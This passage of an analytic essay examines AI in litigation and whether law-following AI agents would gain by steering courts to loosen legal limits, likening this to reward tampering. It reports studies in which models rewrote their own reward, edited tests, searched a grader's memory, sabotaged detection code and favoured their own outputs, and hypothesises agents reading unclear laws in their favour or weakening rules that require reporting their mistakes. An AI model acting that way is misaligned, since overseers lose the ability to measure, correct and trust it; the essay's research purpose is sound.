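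The increase in lawsuits has not brought more victories. The ABA Journal cites University of Miami research in which courts dismissed 61% of federal complaints filed with AI and 54% of those filed without it. This doesn't show that AI makes a case worse, because chatbots may be helping people file hopeless claims they would once have abandoned. Thubron gives the example of Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge. He lost with a handwritten complaint, then lost again with a typed one and 50 further filings, prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. The chief judge ordered staff to shred anything more he sent.

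Some people who use AI to litigate do better. Daniel Jensen, a distributor of cannabis products, used it to take a contract dispute as far as a jury trial in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT in a child-custody case against his ex-wife and prevailed when Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion. Such motions rarely succeed, so the denial is little evidence that ChatGPT helped him.

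When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Matthew Brown over alleged securities violations, he defended himself largely without lawyers, using a network of commercial language models and specialised agents, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026). They did research, drafted filings, analysed the evidence, prepared him for depositions and tested his arguments for weaknesses. The court still granted the SEC partial summary judgment on liability, and the question of remedies was pending in September 2026. Brown wrote the case study himself, so he has an interest in its conclusions, but he reports the loss. He also found that the software was cheap but took a great deal of his time, and that organising and checking the models' work may matter more than which model does it.

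None of these results measures how well AI can choose cases. A lawyer running a campaign turns down most cases, and consumer chatbots may be worst at that part of the job. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, told Law360 that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people no, whereas AI tends to find that everything is possible. An agent that a company had trained to protect the company's long-term interests might behave differently. It would also need to predict how judges will rule, and research on whether language models can reason like judges is mixed.

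### When a chatbot encourages a hopeless case

A federal court in Chicago may soon decide whether an AI developer is responsible for legal help its chatbot gives a user. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she had signed away the right. According to Nippon, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it agreed that he was. She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. She also filed a second lawsuit. One of her citations gave the wrong court and year for a real case about a different kind of claim.

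In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI responds that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require, while praising it as a tool that improves access to justice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks the company wants to benefit from two conflicting positions.

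OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. Nippon's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not the chatbot, and that OpenAI chose how to train the chatbot. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI called them "hyperfocused" on their goal and wrote that they had acted on what they knew. That description is awkward for OpenAI, which now calls ChatGPT a predictor of words.

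The case was still pending in October 2026, and it may not settle the general question. Illinois has a 1917 law that forbids corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The judge could find that the older statute doesn't cover software and leave it to a later case to decide whether the 1917 law does.

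Nippon, which had to answer dozens of filings, is at least better placed than MillerKing, a law firm that sued the "robot lawyer" company DoNotPay on similar grounds. A court dismissed that suit in 2023, partly because MillerKing hadn't shown that DoNotPay's failures had damaged the firm's reputation, as LawNext's *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer* (2023) explains. A broad ruling in Nippon's favour would press developers to make their models refuse legal work, which would have left Dela Torre, Thomas and Sauve without an AI to draft for them. OpenAI's terms have prohibited the use of ChatGPT for legal advice since October 2025, but the clause doesn't stop the model from answering.

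### Cheaper lawsuits and the speed of legal change

*Hyperlaw* (Thompson 2026) argues that AI could change the law faster just by making lawsuits cheaper. In the earlier example of a $1 million claim with trial costs of $100,000 a side, two parties who both give the plaintiff an even chance can settle for anything between $400,000 and $600,000. If AI halves their costs, the range shrinks to $450,000 to $550,000, and they can end up at trial if they disagree about her chances by just over 10 percentage points, instead of 20. More trials give judges more opportunities to alter precedents.

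AI also makes contracts cheaper to write. Parties can use it to agree in advance on who pays if something goes wrong, which leaves them less to fight about. Or they can leave gaps in the contract, because a later lawsuit would cost less. Thompson therefore can't say whether contract and property law will change faster or slower. He is more confident that tort law will change faster. It covers injuries and other wrongs between people who mostly have no contract with each other, so only the lower cost of lawsuits matters.

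His argument depends on the parties disagreeing as much as before. If both sides consult good models and get similar estimates, their disagreement shrinks along with their costs, and they may settle as often as they do now. More trials also don't automatically make more binding law, which requires an appeal and a published opinion, and appellate judges can write only so many opinions. Cheap litigation would certainly give a repeat player more choice. A company or campaign that can afford fifty lawsuits instead of five can settle or drop most of them and appeal the one with the best facts.

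Thompson acknowledges that none of this may happen, because overwhelmed courts could raise filing fees or make standing harder to establish. Raising the $405 fee xAI paid in Colorado to $4,000 would barely affect the company, but it would burden many people without lawyers. Higher fees could leave well-funded parties with an even larger share of the cases that make law.

### Agents as users and makers of law

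In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents to take on three legal roles. They become subjects of law, in practice if not formally, when they do things that would be legal or illegal for a human. They become consumers of law when they use contracts and courts, as an agent might if it bought market data for a start-up and the seller never delivered. They become producers and enforcers of law when they draft, interpret or apply it. Kolt acknowledges that agents can't sue today because they lack personhood and standing, and suggests that they could hire humans to help. At least two websites already offer people for such tasks. A hired human could deliver papers to a courthouse, but would also lack standing without an injury of their own.

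Agents can already help produce law without any standing. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt warns that an agent with influence over rules that also apply to it could write its own law, for example by drafting lenient cryptocurrency regulations and then trading under them. He sees a mild version in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document guiding how its Claude models behave. Anthropic credits several Claude models with contributing to it, in many cases with first drafts. Anthropic's staff invited the models to contribute, so they didn't scheme to get that role.

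Kolt also expects most agents to run on a handful of models, so that agents in different institutions share the same quirks. Suppose an AI developer's lawyers use a model to draft a brief that reads a statute narrowly, and the judge's clerk asks the same model whether the reading is sound. If the model is biased towards narrow readings, the bias will affect both the brief and the answer, and the clerk may mistake the answer for an independent check. The opposing party could point out the weakness in the reading, unless its own lawyers had relied on the same model.

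## Would an agent built to obey the law gain from loosening it?

A model that accidentally leans towards narrow readings of the law could shift the law without gaining from it. A law-following agent might also have a reason to shift the law, because it can pursue its task by any lawful means, including asking a court for a different rule.

### The argument in steps

1. The agent pursues a goal, using only means that current law allows.
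2. At least one legal limit keeps it from achieving more.
3. A court could relax that limit, and it is legal to sue or to help someone else sue.
4. The agent's own limits follow the law, so a favourable ruling would free the agent too.
5. The agent's goal therefore gives it a reason to seek such a ruling, and its duty to obey the law doesn't forbid this.

Supporters of law-following AI want the fourth step to be true. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that follow legal rules. It presents as an advantage that the target for such systems updates "automatically" when legislatures amend the law or courts reinterpret it. It also notes that some technical methods are better than others at quickly removing constraints from a system when the law becomes more permissive. But if the update is automatic, nobody at the developer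 has to approve it.

The third step has exceptions. Courts punish frivolous claims, so a law-following agent couldn't bring them. If the agent also follows the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, it can't sue on its principal's behalf without authority. These rules still allow a well-founded suit with a willing client.

An agent built to obey the law often would not gain from loosening it. The law against arson does not hinder a travel-booking agent, for example, so the agent would gain nothing from its repeal. Whether an agent has a reason to try to loosen a law depends on how much that law hinders its work.

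### The price of a legal limit

The constraint price of a legal limit is how much more an agent could achieve if the limit were relaxed by one step. Economists and mathematicians call it a shadow price. If *V*(*b*) is the best result the agent can get under limit *b*, the constraint price is *V*(*b* + 1) − *V*(*b*).

Suppose an agent runs a shop's telephone marketing. A statute forbids "excessive" calls, and the courts take this to mean more than four calls a year to the same customer. The shop would make $100,000 a year with four calls to each customer, $110,000 with five, $114,000 with six and $113,000 with seven, because by then some annoyed customers would shop elsewhere. (These figures, and all the others in the example, are illustrative.)

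The constraint price is $10,000 a year at a limit of four calls and $4,000 at a limit of five. At six it is zero, since the agent wouldn't make a seventh call even if it could. So the agent gains from relaxing particular limits up to a point, not from weaker law in general. That point may move as agents improve, because a more persuasive agent might profit from a seventh call.

### When a lawsuit is worth its cost

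Now count in thousands of dollars. A ruling that five calls aren't excessive would be worth 10 a year to the shop. It would take three years to get, and the chance of success is 0.2. The agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so that 10 next year is worth 9 today. The expected gain from suing is

0.2 × 10 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.2 × 10 × 0.729/0.1 ≈ 14.6.

If the suit costs 50, it isn't worth bringing. The shop would need a 69% chance of winning to break even.

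But suppose the shop belongs to a chain that runs 1,000 copies of the agent in similar shops, and every copy works for the chain's total profit. One ruling would lift the restriction for all of them, and the suit would still cost 50. The expected gain would be about 14,600. Four copies would be enough to make the suit worthwhile.

This multiplication works only if the copies share a goal. If each one works for an independent shop and counts only that shop's profit, the gain to each is still 14.6, and each does best if another shop pays for the suit. Human businesses have the same problem and form trade associations to solve it. Copies of one model might find it easier to cooperate, or their developer might sue on behalf of all its customers. A precedent also frees competitors, so if part of the 10 comes from customers the shop would win from a rival, that part will shrink when the rival's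 agent starts making a fifth call too.

The agent's time horizon matters as much as the number of copies. An agent whose task ends after two years gains nothing from a ruling in the third year. If the task continues through the fifth year, the agent can count three years of extra profit, and the expected gain for one shop is only about 4. Many of the tasks agents now get end within hours, so those agents have no reason of this kind to care about precedent, but an agent that manages an insurer's claims year after year might have one.

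### Why the choice of case is worth so much

So far, a defeat has cost the shop only its legal fees. But a court might rule that more than three calls is excessive. The shop makes $85,000 a year with three calls, so this ruling would cost it $15,000 a year.

Suppose the first case available involves a shop that kept telephoning a customer in hospital. The chance of a good ruling is 0.2, the chance of a bad one is 0.3, and otherwise the limit stays at four. Before legal costs, the case is worth

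7.29 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) ≈ −18.2

for each copy of the agent, where 7.29 is the discounting term from the earlier sum (0.729/0.1). For 1,000 copies the expected loss is about 18,200, because a bad precedent would bind them all.

In a second case, a shop made its fifth call to warn customers about a faulty heater and mentioned a discount on the replacement. Here the chance of a good ruling is 0.5 and the chance of a bad one is 0.1, and the case is worth about 25.5 per copy, or 25,500 in total.

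The gap between the two cases is therefore about 43,700, nearly 900 times the cost of a suit. An agent working for the whole chain would look for the heater case and avoid the hospital case. If the hospital case belonged to another shop and was already headed to the appeals court, the chain could pay up to 18,200 to end it and still gain. This is the rule value from the settlement model, with the copies in place of a company's future lawsuits.

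### Three ways to build obedience

In the example, the agent would never make the fifth call while it was illegal. An agent designed differently could gain different things from a ruling.

*Law-Following AI* borrows a contrast from legal theory. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only as a way to predict what will happen to him. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that many people take an "internal point of view", accepting legal rules as standards for their own conduct and other people's. The paper's AI henchman, like Holmes's bad man, would treat the law as an expected penalty, while an agent with Hart's internal point of view would treat it as a hard limit. A third kind of agent would share the law's purpose, which here is to protect customers from harassment.

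Under the penalty design, if the shop has a 10% chance each year of paying a fine of 40, its expected penalty is 4. The agent makes the illegal call because the extra 10 it earns exceeds that penalty, leaving the shop an expected gain of 6. A favourable ruling would save the shop only 4. If the expected penalty were 25, the agent would obey the law, and the ruling would be worth the full 10. In general, the ruling is worth the constraint price or the expected penalty, whichever is lower.

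The ruling is worth 10 to a hard-limit agent in both situations. The agent that shares the law's purpose subtracts the harm to customers, so if it puts that harm at 12 a year, it wouldn't make the call even if the call were legal.

| Design | Expected penalty of 4 | Expected penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Obeys; a ruling is worth 10 a year | Obeys; a ruling is worth 10 a year |
| Expected penalty | Breaks the law; a ruling is worth 4 a year | Obeys; a ruling is worth 10 a year |
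| Shared purpose | Makes no fifth call; a ruling is worth nothing | Makes no fifth call; a ruling is worth nothing |

So an agent that treats the law as a hard limit has at least as much to gain from changing it as one that obeys only when obeying serves its goals, and more where enforcement is weak. This is a poor argument for the penalty design, because an agent built that way has less interest in litigation only because it is willing to break the law. A hard-limit agent at least has to persuade a judge first. But a developer who makes an agent more obedient shouldn't expect it to lose interest in changing the law.

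Kolt hopes that an agent with Hart's internal point of view would respect the spirit of a law as well as its wording. Perhaps it would, but accepting a rule doesn't require agreeing with it. *Law-Following AI* quotes a definition on which people can take the internal point of view without believing that the rules are morally legitimate. For example, a taxpayer can accept that she must pay the current rate and still campaign for a lower one. A developer who gives an agent only Hart's attitude therefore ends up with the hard-limit design, in which the agent keeps its full interest in a favourable ruling. That interest changes only if the agent also cares about what the rule protects.

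An agent that shares a law's purpose could still end up in court. If courts counted safety warnings as marketing calls, an agent that cared about customers would have a good reason to challenge that reading. It might also sue to make the limit on marketing calls stricter. Legislatures often write vague words like "excessive" because shopkeepers and customers couldn't agree on a precise limit, so the statute may have no single purpose for the agent to share. An agent too sure of its own view of the purpose could choose cases to impose that view on everyone else.

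Developers would also struggle to tell which kind of agent they had built, because all three designs obey the law when enforcement is strong. Kolt doubts that behavioural tests would distinguish them, since AI systems often find shortcuts to a good score.

### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out whether an AI system could gain by influencing some part of the world. These diagrams show the system's decisions, what it is trying to maximise and other relevant factors, with arrows from causes to effects. One example is a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want only the direct effect, since a system could use polarising posts to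 make a user more predictable.

To isolate the second effect, Everitt and colleagues imagine showing the user an ordinary post after a different post has already changed her opinions. If the number of clicks changes, the system can gain from influencing her opinions, which they call an instrumental control incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, a control incentive on something is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that thing to its goal.

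In the telephone example, the chain is:

*which case to bring → the ruling → the legal limit → the calls the agent can make → profit*

The legal limit lies on the chain, so the agent could have an incentive to control it. An ordinary claim for damages follows a different chain, from the lawsuit to the money to profit, which doesn't go through the limit. The test that isolated the user's opinions can also separate the motive to change the limit from the motive to win damages. It keeps the damages and everything else as they would be without the suit, changes only the legal limit, and checks whether the agent does better. Joe Thomas, who sued Meta over his business's accounts, would probably not do better under this test, because he wanted $75,000 and had little use for a precedent.

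In the diagram, the legal limit needs an arrow to the calls the agent can make, as well as one to the agent's next decision. With only the second arrow, the diagram would show a ruling only as information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if something affects the goal only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A law-following agent that reads a stricter ruling learns something but also loses an option. For an agent that weighs penalties, the extra arrow runs from the legal limit to the fines it expects to pay.

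These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, as Everitt and colleagues stress, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If the agent's task ends before the ruling, no arrow connects the ruling to its goal, and the incentive is impossible. If the task continues, the incentive is possible, and we need a calculation like the one in the example to tell whether it is large enough to matter. For the agent that shares the law's purpose, the diagram may contain the chain of arrows even though the agent would gain nothing from loosening the law.

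The paper on reward tampering also describes a closely parallel case, in which an agent receives wireless updates to its reward function from the manufacturer and discovers that it can design an update of its own. For a law-following agent, court rulings are among the updates. It can't write a ruling, but it may be able to choose which question the court answers next. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, the proposed solutions to reward tampering remove causal links so that the agent no longer gains by interfering. For a law-following agent, that would mean keeping it from influencing the choice of cases or keeping the resulting rulings from changing the agent's limits.

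### The principal's goal is enough

In the telephone example, the extra $10,000 belongs to the shop. An agent that only tries to serve its principal could argue for changing the law because the change would help the principal, as lawyers and lobbyists often do. The agent would not need to want freedom, or have any wishes at all, to do this.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) demonstrated a simple version of AI lobbying with an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. Nay gave the model summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to a given company. It was right 75.1% of the time, not much better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering no. When it classified a bill as relevant, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

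One of the bills would have let the government negotiate the prices of drugs for Medicare patients. The model wrote a letter for a drug company that supported the bill and included a request for more incentives for companies to negotiate, which the company's lobbyist would not have wanted. Nay then added to the prompt that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The next letter included a request that the negotiators take account of the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing.

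The model had nothing to gain from either letter. The second served the company because a person had told the model to do that, and the first suggests that it wouldn't have looked for the company's advantage unprompted. A newer model might do so without being told. In 2021 the security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagined an AI system that knows the world's laws and financial data and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find many new ways around the rules, some too complicated for people to notice. That goal doesn't mention changing the law either, but a profitable lawsuit would fit it.

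An agent might also have a goal of its own, but this requires more assumptions. Training would have to leave the agent with a long-term aim that nobody intended, and the agent would have to act on it. Its interests would still often coincide with its principal's. For example, if a law required human approval before an AI agent moved more than $10,000, a looser rule would benefit both a principal who finds the approvals tedious and an agent that had come to seek independence. An observer could not tell from a lawsuit against the rule which of them it served.

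A looser rule can help an agent at its principal's expense. For example, a law might require agents to report their own mistakes to the people they work for. If an agent advised its principal to settle every case likely to strengthen that rule and fight the ones likely to weaken it, the principal would be paying for a legal strategy that made it less likely to learn of its agent's mistakes.

The law already addresses this second kind of conduct by requiring employees and trustees to avoid conflicts of interest, and Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI assistants to follow similar duties. An agent that followed them couldn't secretly use its principal's lawsuits for its own benefit. But the same duties wouldn't stop it from seeking a ruling that benefits the principal, and might even encourage it to. Designing an agent to follow the law is therefore a better safeguard against the agent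 using litigation for its own ends than against its principal doing so.

Training could also produce this behaviour without the agent forming a plan. If a developer rewarded a claims agent for its client's results over many years, the agent might learn to recommend fighting the cases that make good precedents, just because doing so had earned rewards. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may not need advanced causal reasoning to pursue an instrumental goal. Feedback from real litigation would come years too late for most training, though, so an agent would be more likely to learn the habit in simulated lawsuits, or to work out the strategy from what it had read about campaigns like the NAACP's.

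This motive is not new. Kolt and colleagues compare the risk that AI systems will in effect write their own law with "legal endogeneity", in which the organisations that a law is supposed to control end up controlling the law. Companies have done this with human staff. AI agents would do the work more cheaply, remember thousands of small disputes better, and perhaps run as many copies that all benefit from the same ruling.

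### A cheaper way to loosen a limit

An agent may be able to relax its limits without going to court. It has to decide for itself what a law means before each action, and "excessive" is a vague word. The agent in the shop might conclude that a fifth call isn't excessive if the customer has bought something recently. If it starts making the calls at once, the extra 10 a year is worth 100 today, with no legal costs. The lawsuit would cost 50 and bring in an expected 14.6.

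A biased reading is thus far more tempting than a test case, and it is harder to detect because no judge reviews it unless somebody complains and no opponent argues for the stricter reading. *Law-Following AI* asks how anyone could tell an agent's good-faith effort to find a reasonable interpretation from a rationalisation. It also warns that an agent relying on its own legal judgment could reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them.

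The paper's preferred alternative ties the agent to an outside authority by having it predict how a court would rule. Similarly, when American federal judges have to apply state law on a question the state's courts haven't settled, they predict how the state's highest court would decide.

Predicting court rulings creates a problem for an agent that can also litigate. Suppose the agent expects that in three years a court will allow the fifth call, but only because the chain plans to bring the heater case and settle the hospital case. If the agent treats that forecast as the law today, it benefits from the campaign before any judge has heard it. Forecasting the next ordinary case on the question would avoid this, although "ordinary" would need a definition.

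The choice of interpretive method also matters, and Kolt and colleagues list it among the decisions involved in designing a legally aligned system. Textualists follow a statute's plain meaning, while purposivists ask what it was meant to achieve. Either method can produce the looser reading in a particular dispute. An agent that used one method consistently would sometimes get answers that cost its principal money. An agent free to switch could always pick the method that gave the more convenient answer, and each answer would look defensible on its own.

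### What experiments show about models and their graders

If the argument is right, capable systems will sometimes change the standard they are measured by when that is easier than meeting it. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the AI agents of their time mostly could not seriously tamper with their rewards. Later experiments show that this has changed, though newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

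In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on. Early tasks rewarded it for flattering the user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without the training in cheating never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Such edits were rare, and the experimenters had designed the earlier tasks to lead up to them, but the model had never seen the reward code in training.

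By 2025 similar behaviour was appearing without such preparation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks and in fewer than 1% on another set of tasks. METR suggested that this was partly because the scoring code was visible to o3 in the first set. In one task from that set, o3 had to write a faster program, and it wrote one that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled part of the system that measured its speed. When METR asked o3 whether the user intended such tricks, its answer was no.

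In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published later that year, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. But when the researchers told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in that setting, it still used them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

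These results support one part of the argument, that a model may notice how its score is produced and interfere with it. They are weaker evidence about lawsuits, because the tampering took minutes and only a few lines of code, whereas a precedent takes years and the cooperation of a client, a lawyer and several judges. The models could also see the scoring code, while nobody can predict exactly how a court will rule.

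It is harder to tell what difference permission makes. In METR's tests, o3 interfered with its grader although it could tell that the user didn't want this. A lawsuit, by contrast, is allowed, so even an agent that carefully avoids cheating might be willing to sue. On the other hand, Anthropic's last result suggests that learning to use a shortcut doesn't necessarily make a model behave worse in general if it has been told the shortcut is acceptable. An agent that learned to bring well-chosen test cases might therefore stay honest in everything else.

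For now, many AI systems don't obey the law reliably enough for the problem to arise fully, and an agent that is willing to break a rule has less need of a court to change it. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model carried out insider trading, and say that developers don't generally design current systems to comply with the law. According to Kolt, the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude don't include compliance with the law. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 weren't treating the law as a hard limit, since a person who did the same would be committing a crime.

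Citing unpublished projects at his research group, Kolt also reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its compliance. If developers get better at this, the incentive to change the law will matter more, because illegal shortcuts will no longer be available.

### Do models read unclear laws in their own favour?

A model could interpret unclear laws in favour of itself, its developer or the person it works for. Kolt and colleagues describe the evaluation of legal alignment as a young field. The benchmarks in their survey test whether systems comply with particular rules, such as the EU's privacy regulation and AI Act, and another study tests legal methods for resolving ambiguity in the principles that developers give their models. None of the evaluations they describe checks whether a model's interpretation of an unclear law depends on who would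 benefit. Developers may have run such checks privately, and others may have appeared since the survey.

The nearest evidence comes from a different task, grading text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than those of other models or people, even when human judges thought the summaries equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger the preference. The models may simply have preferred familiar prose, with no self-interest involved, but the result does show that a model can favour itself in a job that is supposed to be neutral.

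A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write a few hundred short disputes over unclear statutes and prepare several versions of each, changing only who gains from the narrow reading: the developer of the model under test, a rival developer, a shop, or an AI agent like the model itself. An unbiased model would choose the narrow reading equally often in every version. If the tested model chose it in 60% of the disputes when its own developer benefited and 45% when a rival did, the 15-point gap would measure the bias.

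The test would need some controls. A model may have read more legal arguments by its own developer's lawyers than by a small shop's, so researchers should also try invented companies and tell the model which one built it. They should also include disputes in which the stricter reading helps the developer, to separate favouritism from a general tendency to read laws narrowly. Because models can sometimes recognise a test, some disputes should come up during ordinary work, where the agent has to decide what a law permits before it can finish its task. A bias that appeared only there would matter most, because the agent would be interpreting its own limits without a judge.

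## When is seeking a favourable ruling legitimate, and when does it resemble reward tampering?

An agent that helps to bring a lawsuit has to convince a judge, so it seems unfair to call the lawsuit tampering. If the agent instead quietly read an unclear law in its own favour, nobody would review that reading unless someone complained. The table compares a coding agent that edits the tests used to score its program with an agent that helps its principal bring a test case to relax a law that binds them both.

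| | Editing the tests | Bringing a test case |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the rule | The agent | A judge, if the agent's side wins |
| Who argues against the change | Nobody | Usually the other party |
| Who can read the reasons | Nobody, unless the edit comes to light | Anyone who reads the court's opinion |
| How to undo the change | The developer restores the old tests | A higher court overrules the decision, or the legislature amends the law |
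| Whether the rule's makers wanted it changed this way | No | Generally yes |

Each of these differences can shrink or disappear in a particular lawsuit.

### The judge and the opponent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a judge decides a new case. She starts with the statutes and precedents, which may force her to a result she dislikes. If they support several answers, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and her reasons guide later judges. A litigant seeking a favourable ruling therefore has to persuade a judge who can refuse, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward by editing a file of tests doesn't have to persuade anyone.

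The judge's independence protects the law less when one side has influenced which cases reach her, as the company in the earlier example did by settling the strong claims.

The most important difference between litigation and reward tampering is probably that litigation has an opponent. The other party can produce missing documents, cite the cases that the agent left out and explain who would be hurt by the change. But some opponents are too poor to do this well, and others never appear. In *Miller*, the sawn-off shotgun case, the Supreme Court heard only the government. If the trial record is one-sided too, even a careful appeals court can't do much.

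A lawsuit can also lack a real opponent. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord under a rent-control law because the landlord had asked him to. The tenant never met the lawyer who represented him and didn't read the complaint. The trial judge held the law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the two sides weren't really opposed. An AI agent that controlled or paid both sides of a dispute would be close to editing its own tests, even if a real judge decided the case.

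### Public reasons and ways back

Kolt and colleagues argue that officials who must give reasons are easier to control, because the public can't watch every decision as it happens. They also point out that many leading reward models, which developers use to score an AI system's answers during training, aren't public. A change in the law that comes with a published opinion is therefore more open than much ordinary AI training, and far more open than tampering.

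But the judge writes the published reasons, and they don't explain why the agent's side chose this plaintiff or which other cases it settled first. Some orders contain no reasons, like the single sentence with which the Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota's "nudification" law. Courts that had to answer thousands of extra lawsuits might also publish more opinions than anyone could follow. Kolt raises a similar concern about AI agents that make law themselves, warning that they could produce legal rules so quickly that people wouldn't know what the law was at a given time.

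A court ruling is often harder to reverse than reward tampering. Once a developer notices an edited test, restoring the old one takes minutes, while Congress seldom reverses a court's ruling. Tampering is dangerous mainly because it can stay hidden while training reinforces it, whereas a bad precedent can last for decades even though it is visible from the first day.

### What the rule's makers wanted

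When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether the user had intended its reward hacking, o3 said no. By contrast, a legislature that writes "reasonable" or "excessive" into a statute expects courts to work out the details in later disputes, so seeking a favourable reading of such a word can be consistent with what the legislature intended.

The U.S. Supreme Court has even found value in lawsuits that fail. In *BE&K Construction v. NLRB* (2002), a company had sued several unions and lost, and the federal labour board then ruled that the suit had been unlawful retaliation. The Court rejected the board's standard, which let it punish reasonable suits that had failed and had a retaliatory motive. One of the Court's reasons was that unsuccessful suits "promote the evolution of the law" by developing theories that judges may accept later.

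Nay gives a reason for concern even if every lawsuit is honest. He wants AI systems to learn human values from the law. If AI systems begin to influence the law, the law becomes a worse record of those values, and this could happen gradually even if no system has strong goals of its own. An agent that reshapes the law would then resemble the coding agent after all, because both would make a measure of what people want less accurate.

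Nay makes this argument about lobbying, and it is weaker when applied to courts. He trusts legislation as a record of public values partly because legislators who misjudge public opinion may lose their jobs. Federal judges serve for life, so their precedents were never as good a record of those values. Nay also objects only to AI influence that doesn't directly extend what people intend, so his objection doesn't cover a test case that a person decides to bring and uses an agent to prepare.

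### The objection from *Button*

A serious objection to comparing strategic litigation with reward tampering is that people have a right to seek legal change in court, and many who did so are now admired for it. If choosing a plaintiff and a legal question to loosen an unwelcome rule is tampering, then the NAACP tampered with segregation law. The main legal support for this objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. Button* (1963).

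Two years after *Brown*, Virginia extended its ban on soliciting legal business to organisations that hired lawyers for cases in which they were not parties and had no money at stake. The ban therefore covered the NAACP, whose lawyers explained school desegregation at meetings of black parents and brought printed forms on which the parents could authorise a lawsuit. Virginia's highest court held that the NAACP was breaking the law.

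The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It called the NAACP's litigation "a form of political expression", which the First Amendment protects, and said litigation may be the only practical way for a minority that can't win elections to seek change. The Court added that the same protection would cover people who opposed the NAACP's aims, and that it doesn't depend on whether an idea is true, popular or useful. A company that sues to escape a regulation therefore can't lose this protection just because its cause is less admirable.

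### Does the right cover an agent?

One reply is that this right belongs to people and the organisations they form. Kolt and colleagues stress that designing AI systems to follow the law doesn't imply giving them legal rights. The reply is correct about current law, but courts have extended the right before. The Court let the NAACP claim the right although it was a corporation, and later decisions applied *Button* to trade unions' economic claims. Some scholars now want AI agents to have private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, because they think this would encourage agents to cooperate with humans. Kolt warns that broad rights could help agents develop rules that serve goals hostile to human interests, as some corporations have shaped the law for anti-social purposes.

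A better reply is that obedience serves a different purpose in an agent than in a citizen. A citizen who pays a tax while campaigning against it is doing what a democracy expects of her. Developers would build obedience into an agent because they can't fully check what it is trying to achieve. The law would then help keep the agent safe, and a single ruling could remove that safeguard from every copy. In addition, the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. *Button* stopped Virginia from punishing the NAACP, but it doesn't oblige a developer to sell an agent that brings test cases.

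This reply is strongest for laws that keep agents under human control, such as a duty to report their own mistakes. It is much weaker for the limit on marketing calls, because that limit would also bind a shop with human callers, and relaxing it wouldn't make an agent harder to supervise.

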